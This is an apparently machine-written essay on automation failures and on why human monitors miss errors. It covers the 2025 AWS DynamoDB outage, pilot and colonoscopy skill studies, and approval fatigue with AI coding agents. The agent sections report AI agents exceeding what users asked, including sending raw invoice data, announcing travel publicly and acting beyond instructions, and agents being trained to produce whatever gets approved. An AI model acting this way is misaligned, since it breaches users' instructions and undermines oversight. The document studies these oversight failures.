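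DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, and gets back the numerical address of a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers. AWS constantly changes these addresses as it adds capacity or routes around faults, so it automated the updates. A component called the Planner writes plans that list the load balancers and their shares of the traffic, and another called the Enactor updates DNS to match. AWS ran three Enactors in separate groups of data centres so updates would continue if one failed.

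Each Enactor checked only once, before it began, that its plan was newer than the one in force. This was normally enough because applying a plan took very little time. The Enactors used a lock to take turns, and that evening one of them failed to get it several times in a row, which Howard described as very unusual. While it waited, the Planner produced many newer plans and a second Enactor applied one of them.

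At 11:48 p.m. the delayed Enactor wrote its old plan over the new one, relying on a check that had been correct when it ran but was now out of date. The second Enactor then started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans many generations older than the one it has just applied. The clean-up chose plans by age, and nothing stopped it from deleting the old plan, which was now in use. Deleting that plan removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

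Anyone who looked up the database now got a normal reply with zero addresses and no error message. The Enactors were still running and constantly had new plans to install, so they might have repaired the empty record at once, but a recovery feature prevented it. With each update, an Enactor also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that an operator could go back to it. Installing the new plan and saving the pointer had to succeed together or not at all. Since the active plan no longer existed, the pointer had nothing to point to. The code could not handle that, so every update failed. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) rightly emphasizes the role of reliability technology in the failure. The outage required both the spare Enactors and the rollback pointer, which AWS had added to make the system safer.

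That left the repair to people. The responsible team received hundreds of alarms, and the one that pointed directly to the cause got lost among them. According to Kazuya's transcript, sorting through them took 15 minutes. The team had practised for a stalled system, but many of its tools relied on the Enactor, the component that had broken. The records also had long machine-generated identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed tired engineers in the middle of the night.

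By 12:38 a.m. the engineers had traced the outage to the directory. By 1:15 they had used temporary fixes to reconnect some internal services and repair important tools, and by 2:25 they had restored all the addresses. They also turned off the Planner and the Enactors in every AWS region, finishing at 5:38 a.m. They did not yet know exactly what the fault was, but they knew it could occur in any region.

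#### After the database came back

DynamoDB was reachable again in under three hours, but AWS's customers had problems for almost 12 more hours. Other automated systems caused much of this later trouble by reacting to the failure and then to the recovery.

AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual computers that run on physical servers. A management system keeps a lease on each server, a temporary record that the system manages that server, and renews it with a check every few minutes. The check depends on the DynamoDB database, so leases expired one after another while DynamoDB was unreachable. Virtual computers that had already started kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

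At 2:25 a.m. the management system began to set up leases again across the whole fleet. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and it then queued more. AWS called this "congestive collapse". It also fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the overload continued after the database was working again. Like the shop's servers handling requests from customers who had given up, the management system was working on leases that had already timed out.

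Engineers had no established procedure for this situation and tried several measures without success. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the management system's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease. Huang and colleagues had found the same two remedies, reducing load and restarting, in many cases.

New virtual computers also need network settings before they can communicate, and a large backlog of undelivered settings had built up overnight. The system that distributes them fell behind at 6:21, so some computers started without a working connection. AWS's load-balancing service began using these computers before their settings arrived. This common-cause error made health checks fail, pass a little later and fail again, even where the equipment was healthy. Automation removed the equipment from the directory after each failed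 check and restored it after each passed one.

The constant switching overloaded the health-check system. Its checks ran late, and the delays triggered automatic failover away from whole groups of data centres. This left some customers with too little capacity for their traffic, much as the shop's seven servers were too few for 800 requests. Monitoring had detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 engineers disabled the automatic failover. All the healthy equipment went back into service and the connection errors stopped. Engineers turned failover back on at 2:09 p.m., shortly after EC2 recovered.

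Other automatic responses disrupted services downstream. From 7:04 a.m., automation responded to the failed health checks by terminating machines used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. Replacing them is normally routine, but EC2 was still having trouble starting new machines, so engineers held back Lambda's less urgent work to protect the rest. Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, automatically replaces machines when their access credentials expire. The replacements could not start, and groups of machines that were partway through the change stopped answering queries. Engineers acted at 6:45 a.m. to keep the backlog from growing, but did not restore the last of these groups until 4:05 the next morning.

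AWS's support site moved to another region as designed, but a system that supplied account information began returning invalid answers. AWS had built the site to bypass that system if it gave no usable response, but the invalid answers did not trigger the bypass. The site locked customers out, and they could not open or update support cases until 2:40 a.m. The altimeter reading of −8 feet was a similar failure, because the computer labelled it normal.

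#### The repairs

The database team had a tested fix by 22 October. It reached the first region on the 24th and all regions by the 28th, when the DNS automation was running normally again. To test the fix, the engineers built a mathematical model of every state the system could be in and compared it with the code. Howard said that the original design turned out to be correct but the code had drifted from it in small details over the years, so a review of the design alone would have missed the fault.

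For the other systems, AWS promised to test the lease-recovery process, limit incoming network work based on queue length, and cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove. Howard's talk covered only DynamoDB, so it doesn't show how far these changes had progressed.

### Facebook and Reddit

Facebook had a similar loop in 2010, which started with a program meant to repair errors. The program checked configuration values, the settings that tell software how to behave, and replaced any invalid value in the cache with a fresh copy from a permanent store. This worked well as long as only the cache was wrong. On 23 September, according to Facebook (2010), the company changed a value in the permanent store, and the program treated the new value as invalid. Every machine that used the setting tried to fix it at once. The databases behind the store received hundreds of thousands of queries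 a second and could not keep up.

The clients then made the overload worse. When an overloaded database returned an error, the client treated the error as another invalid value and deleted the cached copy, so it had to query the database again. Engineers corrected the original value, but the queries kept coming. To break the loop, they had to cut off all traffic to the databases, which meant turning off Facebook. They let people back gradually once the databases had recovered. The site was down or unreachable for many users for about two and a half hours, Facebook's worst outage in more than four years. The company switched off the repair program.

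When the program could not check a value, it treated the value as wrong. The shop's control program makes a similar mistake when a reply is missing. At Facebook the mistake made the overload worse, because the program responded to an overloaded database by sending it more work.

Reddit's outage of 11 August 2016 began while engineers were moving the site to a new registry of live servers. The site's autoscaler, a program that added servers at busy times and removed them at quiet ones, used the registry to determine which servers were running. The engineers had foreseen that the autoscaler could interfere with the move. Williams, in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, describes their plan to stop the autoscaler, connect each server to the new registry, and then start the autoscaler again.

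Engineers stopped the autoscaler and had moved about a third of the servers when those servers suddenly shut down. A configuration tool called Puppet reset machines to their prescribed state every half hour. That state included a running autoscaler, so Puppet restarted it. The autoscaler was still reading the old registry, which no longer listed the moved servers, so it terminated them as unhealthy.

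Reddit's engineers had switched the autoscaler off first, as the shop's engineer would have to, but Puppet, a second piece of automation, restarted it. Puppet's instructions didn't distinguish between an autoscaler that had crashed, which would have been helpful to restart, and one that somebody had stopped on purpose. Williams suggests that a command at the top of the autoscaler's script telling it to exit immediately would have kept it harmless even after a restart.

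New servers soon replaced the lost ones, but the replacement caches started empty. Requests that the caches would have answered went straight to the databases, which could not handle them. The Register's *Reddit explains outage* (2016) reported that the site was down for over an hour and that the servers were not running normally until three hours after the outage began. It also reported that the restarted system was the registry, whereas Williams, who led Reddit's infrastructure development team, says it was the autoscaler.

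Automatic repairs had also caused trouble at Reddit earlier that year, when a news story drew so many comments that engineers moved its discussion to a separate processing queue. Some older comments were still waiting in the ordinary queue, so replies appeared without the comments they answered. The site's self-repair code detected the gap and repeatedly requested that the discussion be rebuilt, until the requests filled the memory of the system that handled all of Reddit's queues. The engineers had to restart that system, losing everything waiting in the queues. Williams concluded that a quota on each queue would have confined the problem to one discussion.

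In 2011, Reddit's software also assumed that a database was down whenever a query to it failed. When a query to the main database failed, the software removed that database from its list and treated the next one, a backup copy, as the main one. New posts then went into the copy, and the engineers lost them when they later rebuilt it. They first blamed an overloaded disk and bought better hardware. They found the real fault only after a few months without apparent problems, when routine maintenance accidentally took the main database offline. A mistaken failover can therefore do damage without anyone noticing an outage.

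### How often people have to step in

These cases might suggest that people usually have to step in when automation is involved. The best-known attempt to measure how often this happens is Nash's (2024) *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, which draws on the VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 software incident reports. Nash searched the collection for terms such as "automation", "load balancer", "self-healing" and "retry storm" and found 459 reports. She classified the part automation played in them, such as detecting the problem, contributing to it or hindering the repair. Her final set contained 189 reports. People had to intervene to resolve 75% of the incidents that involved automation.

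That figure leaves out the problems automation dealt with before they became incidents, so it isn't a failure rate for automation. At one company, 10,000 things might go wrong in a year. Automation deals with 9,900 of them before anyone notices, and people have to help with 75 of the 100 that become incidents. At a second company, 200 things might go wrong. Automation deals with 100, and people have to help with 75 of the other 100. A study of incident reports would give 75% for both companies, although people had to help with fewer than one problem in a hundred at the first and more than one in three at the second.

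The published reports are not a fair sample of incidents either, because companies choose what to publish. AWS promises a public report only for events with broad and significant impact, and its list has 18 from April 2011 to October 2025. An incident that automation ended within a minute would rarely qualify. The search terms also bias the sample, since a report containing "retry storm" is almost certainly about automation that went wrong. Nash's figure is not compared with incidents that did not involve automation, so it cannot show whether automation makes human intervention more or less likely.

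Missing reports can also make experts look less useful than they are. In Google's podcast interview *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, Nash argued that experts are a large part of the reason incidents don't happen, and are also how companies get out of them. She may be right, but incident databases omit the dangerous changes that engineers stop, as well as the failovers that work. Only a company's internal records could show how much experts and automation each contribute, and those records would have to include successful automatic repairs.

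The study is better evidence for the narrower claim that when an incident is serious enough for a company to write about, automation has usually not fully resolved it, and someone needs to know how to finish. In the same interview, Nash said that she likes automation and that more AI will make experts more necessary.

### Why AWS keeps its automation

AWS wrote that services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of directory records, and that automation is crucial for adding capacity, coping with hardware failures and spreading traffic efficiently. If a person needed one minute to check each of 200,000 records, checking them all once would take 139 days without a break, and the first entries would be out of date long before the end. People would also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues attributed around 45% of the triggers they found to engineers' errors, such as bad configuration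 changes and undetected bugs.

Automation also makes repairs that go unnoticed. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, with hundreds of machines behind each one, so some equipment will always be failing. In his account of the outage, Howard still advised using health checks wherever possible. His employer acted consistently with that advice, turning failover back on within five hours and the DNS automation within about a week, once it had fixed the fault.

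Some of the automation also did not need to act so quickly. With the Planner and the Enactors off that week, the directory stayed as it was. DynamoDB could manage for a while without adding capacity, because it forecasts its needs weeks or months ahead and installs capacity well before it needs it. Howard said that most of the new plans had come from routine capacity changes, which were not urgent. If the Planner had produced fewer plans, the fault might never have come to light.

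One remedy would be to send routine changes through a slow, careful process and keep a fast one for emergencies, such as moving traffic away from a failing group of data centres. Howard considered this but saw that the fast process would seldom run, because emergencies are rare, so engineers could not be sure it would work when they needed it. Using a single process for everything tests it every day, but then a fault in a routine update can take down the whole region.

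## Why people are poor monitors of reliable automation

AWS kept its automation and, as is usual, relied on engineers to notice when it went wrong. This arrangement can fail for three separate reasons: people's attention drops when little happens, they check a machine less when it has usually been right, and some decisions come too fast or depend on too much data for anyone to check them in time. Shorter shifts might help with boredom, but they would not give engineers the facts they need to judge a decision.

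### Watching for rare events

Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare signals vigilance. In a classic experiment, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. Bainbridge cited his 1950 work when she claimed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. She concluded that people cannot do the basic job of monitoring for unlikely faults, so an automatic audible alarm has to do it.

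Bainbridge gave no data for the half-hour limit, so it is best treated as a rough guide. She described effective monitoring beyond that point as impossible, but vigilance experiments generally find only that people miss more signals as a session goes on. Her conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. If a fault is equally likely at any moment of an eight-hour shift, there is a 15 in 16 chance that it will come after the first half hour.

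Bainbridge thought operators who control a process by hand would notice odd behaviour in the variables they use to control it, but might be just as poor as people monitoring automation at noticing changes in the others. A traditional way to make operators look at readings is to have them keep a log, but she noted that people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are".

### When automation is usually right

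An alert operator can still fail to check the automation when she has other work and has never had to step in. This reduced checking of automation that has usually been right is called automation complacency. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested it by having people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation while doing other tasks by hand. Participants were worse at noticing the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The problem disappeared when monitoring was the only task, which suggests that participants had moved their attention to work that seemed to need it more.

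A related problem is automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the automation did not report it. The shop's engineer makes the first mistake if she believes a screen showing ten dead servers while orders are still coming in. She makes the second if the screen shows no fault and she therefore doesn't notice that orders have stopped.

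Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They explained both largely in terms of attention, since complacency appears when several tasks compete for it. Both problems occurred in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias.

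Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers who use AI coding agents. These agents may ask permission before they run a command or read a file. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear of and how freely they approve actions. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of seven types of action. These results are self-reported and cannot show that knowledge of the risks makes anyone careless, but they are evidence against the idea that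 warning people about the risks is enough.

### One error in 10,000

Suppose one automated action in 10,000 is wrong, at random, and a monitor reviews 100 actions a day. She will see an error once every 100 days on average, but she has a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100 days and an 8% chance of seeing none in a working year of 250 days.

Each request the operator opens is 99.99% likely to be fine, and she is right to expect that, but the expectation changes how she treats anything odd. If 1% of the correct actions look suspicious at first, she has about one false suspicion a day, and about 100 for each real error. Each one takes time to investigate and turns out to be nothing, so by the time the real error comes, she has had months of practice in explaining away things that look wrong.

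Her experience can also mislead her about the automation. If she catches only one error in five, she finds one every 500 days. Unless the missed errors come to light in some other way, she will think the automation is five times as reliable as it is. That gives her a reason to check less, and when she checks less she finds even fewer errors. (She also gets little practice in dealing with errors, which is a separate problem.)

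One remedy is to give the monitor more errors to find. Bainbridge warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* instead recommends planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the monitor catches them. With one planted error a day, she would see an error every day instead of every few months, and her employer would learn how much she misses. The paper acknowledges that these checks are also workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge her performance.

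### Decisions too fast to follow

Even an operator who never tires has to know what correct behaviour looks like. In some chemical processes, the temperature must follow a set course over several hours, so a reading that is right at noon may be wrong at one o'clock. A display can show the target beside the reading, but Bainbridge pointed out that a computer able to generate the target could also make the comparison, and that operators won't watch a display if the computer is very unlikely to fail.

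Bainbridge argued that if a person must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even where other methods would work better. She cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

Coding agents have brought this problem to ordinary office work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. A permission request may also omit information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a short setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

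In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing information matters by having 80 unpaid volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has asked the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a report. The request sounds fine, but the agent has built the report from the raw invoices.

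Volunteers who saw only a short description of the agent's next action approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the safe ones. Another group also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. They approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests and 87.5% of the safe ones. Half the requests were unsafe, so people cannot have made these mistakes because unsafe requests were rare. Many of those with the short description lacked the facts they needed and could not have learned them by paying closer attention.

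Reading the facts raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 39, which for 100 requests a day would mean a little over an hour instead of 27 minutes. People still approved almost a third of the unsafe requests. People shown a display that connected the relevant steps approved 24%, but with 20 people in each group, the improvement over the plain log could be due to chance.

### Alarms that need watching too

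Bainbridge's answer to poor vigilance was the automatic alarm, which saves people from watching a steady reading but leaves them to decide whether the alarm is right. When the health check described earlier reported a fault, it was wrong about ten times in eleven. If it woke an engineer each time, she would soon learn that she could usually ignore it. Her conclusion would be reasonable given her experience, but acting on it would sometimes leave customers with a broken server.

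An alarm can also fail silently, which looks the same to the operator as when nothing is wrong. She is unlikely to notice the failure, because she relies on the alarm and has stopped watching the readings herself. Bainbridge suggested "even alarms on alarms" for rare events that someone must notice quickly. For example, the alarm system could send a test message every minute, and a separate device could sound if the messages stopped.

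The two devices should not share a power supply, or one fault could disable both. Someone still has to test the arrangement periodically, but a scheduled test is much easier than constant watching.

The opposite problem is an alarm flood, in which too many alarms arrive at once for the operator to assess each one. Reading 300 alarms at three seconds each takes 15 minutes. A single fault can cause a flood, because every component that depends on the faulty part may raise its own alarm. Bainbridge warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators rather than help them. AWS's database team faced an alarm flood in October 2025.

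Software can group alarms that seem to have the same cause or hide the less important ones. Bainbridge wanted some analysis of this kind in large plants, where an operator could not otherwise get to the right place quickly. But the software has to infer the cause, and if it is wrong, it may hide the alarm that matters. Its inference is therefore another signal that someone needs to validate, when the operator has the least time to do so.

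### What people do with approval prompts

Approval prompts give the monitor a series of decisions to make, but users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of them. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have called approval fatigue, the habit of approving without scrutiny after many prompts, a core vulnerability.

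A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If one request in 10,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.99% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It notes that users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans, and takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. But a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, so the difference is weak evidence of closer review.

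Better evidence comes from requests known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

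These testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check. People who click quickly may also get through more prompts, so fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. The low overall figure is still hard to explain unless most of the testers were not really reading the prompts.

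People did much better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The participants worked outside the software industry and supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action blocked 60% of the overreach and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

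| Study | Reviewers | How common bad requests were | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 in 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 in 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 20 volunteers | 6 in 12 | 67.5% |

People refused more bad requests where these were common, which is consistent with people paying less attention when bad requests are rare. The comparison can't establish this, because the tasks, the wording and the kinds of error also differed. Some of the overreach in Yan's study was harmless enough that people wanted it. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

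Yan's study also gives some reason to doubt that fewer prompts will restore attention. Another group set rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. It approved 67% of the overreach it saw, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Because the first group's rules determined which requests it saw, the two groups did not judge quite the same set.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 real-world reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer line comments. The rise depended on each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which suggests that improvements in the agents don't explain it. The typical code change did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Reviewers may still have learned which of an agent's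 habits are harmless, so some of the increase could be justified.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported Anthropic's finding that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of work steps to 9%. Anthropic thinks that users move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise a long piece of writing or coding, but it works badly for a command that deletes files, which may finish before anyone can read it.

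In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of users said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but only 20% logged or audited its actions. Developers who reviewed code carefully did not reliably do the same for actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance.

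Most approvals are probably correct, but many are also careless. Because the requests are usually acceptable, people stop reading them closely enough to find the exceptions. An approval is then weak evidence that anyone checked the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that developers who treat such approvals as proof of good work may train agents to produce whatever gets approved quickly.

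### When it makes sense to check less

Some of this inattention is reasonable. Attention given to checking one thing is not available for another, and a person who examined every action of a reliable machine would waste most of her day. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

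Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss if nobody catches it, measured in work time, and c the time the check takes. Checking is worthwhile on average when p × d × L is greater than c. If one action in 10,000 is wrong and a ten-second check always catches the error, checking is worthwhile only when an uncaught error would lose more than 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours of work. Checking makes no sense for an edit that someone can undo in a minute, but it may well be worthwhile before an agent deletes a company's live database. If the check catches only one error in five, the loss has to exceed about 139 hours, so inattentive checking isn't worthwhile even when the stakes are fairly high.

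Selective checking can work much better than checking every action. Suppose 1% of the actions are deletions and these contain half of the errors. One deletion in 200 is then wrong, and a monitor who checks only deletions looks at one action a day instead of 100 and still sees half of the errors. A ten-second check that catches every wrong deletion saves time on average if an error wastes more than about 33 minutes.

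In a survey of 115 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of those who answered said they check more carefully when a request would write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Wu and colleagues, however, found that at least 21% of developers often approved actions without close review in each of the seven categories they asked about, which included destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets.

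The case for checking less also depends on knowing p, and a monitor's own experience is a poor guide to it. After 10,000 actions without a visible error, the true error rate could easily be one in 5,000. At that rate, even a monitor who caught every error would see none in about 14% of such runs. When Anthropic tested its automatic check, it could collect only 52 real cases of Claude doing more than users wanted, all of which somebody had noticed. A company that wants its staff to check less therefore has to examine a random sample of actions thoroughly, including ones nobody suspected, to find out how often the automation is wrong.

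## How operators lose skill, and what keeps it

An operator who catches the automation making a mistake still has to correct it. The shop's engineer has not put a server back into use by hand for two years. How well she copes depends on what kind of skill the work takes, how well she learned it and how recently she used it.

### Hand skill, diagnosis and invention

Hand skill is the ability to move a control by the right amount at the right moment. People acquire it by repetition, until it takes almost no thought. In studies Bainbridge cited, experienced operators brought a process from one level to another in very few actions, while beginners made it oscillate around the target. An expert knows what a control will do without waiting to see. Once she loses that feel, she has to adjust, wait and adjust again, and she can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant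 or from her own clumsy correction.

Diagnostic skill is the ability to work out from the readings what has gone wrong. It includes remembering which instruments to compare and keeping track of the causes already ruled out. Operators learn it by diagnosing faults and finding out whether they were right.

Some faults have no written procedure, so the operator has to invent a response. To do that, she needs to know how the process can behave. According to Bainbridge, operators form beliefs about a plant as they learn to run it, and use those beliefs to come up with things to try. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge also expected operators to forget most of what they were taught in a classroom if they did no practical exercises, because they would have nothing to connect it to.

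Manual skills generally last longer than cognitive ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues of research on skills people had stopped using, which found that cognitive and accuracy-based tasks decayed faster than physical ones. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations. One likely reason is that a pilot who moves a control too far sees the aircraft respond and corrects the error within seconds, whereas nothing immediately reminds her of a step she has forgotten.

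The skill loss described so far affects people who once had the skill. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Experts who have gone rusty need a refresher, but that is not enough for newcomers who have only watched the automation and never learned the skill. Researchers can measure what experts lose by testing them before and after automation arrives, but to find out what newcomers fail to learn, they have to compare them with people who learned without it.

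### What airline pilots keep and lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a NASA simulator to find out which skills survive in an automated cockpit. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, with nearly three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

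The 16 pilots' hand flying was mostly sound. On arrival, using only the basic instruments, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 attempts and from the assigned altitude five times. With the autopilot on, they made no course errors and one altitude error. They had more trouble with a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed the assigned speed 12 times out of 32. Only two said they practised with all the automation off at least sometimes.

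The researchers then took away the navigation computer and asked the pilots to find their way with radio beacons. All 16 had learned this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune a beacon, and fifteen could fly to it. But four never set the final course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they went wrong when they failed to check the chart, figure out where they were and decide what came next.

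In the last test, the researchers made an instrument fail after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of it.

| Faulty reading | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Strayed or nearly stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude, on one altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading, on one indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Airspeed, on every indicator | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

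Almost every pilot noticed the problem, but many kept following the bad instrument. When the false airspeed brought on a stall warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots earlier in their careers, so they cannot show that anyone got worse, and some pilots may never have diagnosed faults well. The copilot also had instructions not to point out problems, and a copilot on a normal flight might have caught several of these errors. The difference between hand flying and navigation is harder to dismiss, because the same pilots did both. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors. The researchers suggest that pilots keep the skill if they follow along while the computer navigates, but the link could also arise because less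 able pilots concentrate less.

The study of fine-motor skill, Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the needles* (2016), is less reassuring about hand flying. They tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Gan and Gan report that recent practice predicted performance more strongly than total experience or time since flight school did. This doesn't prove that practice made the difference, because pilots who are already good at hand flying may do it more often. Still, if the skill lasted indefinitely once learned, recent practice should hardly matter.

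The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot was more than 300 feet off the target altitude or more than 10 knots off the target speed. A pilot can lose a good deal of precision and stay within those limits, and Bainbridge expected the skill of making fine adjustments to fade. Pilots therefore seem to keep enough hand-flying skill for a routine arrival, but perhaps not for a demanding approach in bad weather.

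### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some clinics now use AI software that marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of quality, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance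 alone is unlikely to explain it.

This was an observational study, with no random assignment of doctors or patients to a period with or without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and detection may have been changing anyway. If clinics tended to use the AI for certain kinds of patients, those examined without it would no longer be typical. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. According to another review, *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, the differences in patients and procedures should have favoured higher detection in the later period. This is evidence against the simplest objection, that those differences caused the fall, but the researchers could not adjust for factors that nobody recorded.

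Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors had not necessarily lost a skill. They were still doing hundreds of examinations without it, and three months is a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise a growth. They may instead have got used to software pointing things out and searched less thoroughly without it. Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travel less across the image when they use such software. A doctor who has forgotten how to recognise growths needs retraining, but one who has changed her habits may recover after a time without the AI.

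*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
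|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 past colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. Their rate also looks higher afterwards than before, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The four who did most of the examinations in the last phase had found polyps more often than the other three before they had the AI. The less experienced doctors apparently neither lost skill nor learned much from the software.

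The trial was fairly large, and its results make a lasting loss as big as the Polish one unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after the AI arrived were 0.69 times the odds before. The ratio for the experienced Norwegians, not adjusted for differences between patients, was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. But the trial does not refute the Polish study. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI altogether, while the Polish ones were switching between examinations with and without it. The AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning over about two years could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

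Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after clinics introduced AI, and the best doctors kept improving. This study has the same weakness, since doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. Together, the studies make a temporary drop plausible in doctors who alternate between working with and without AI, but the evidence for permanent deskilling is weak.

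### Newcomers who learn with an assistant

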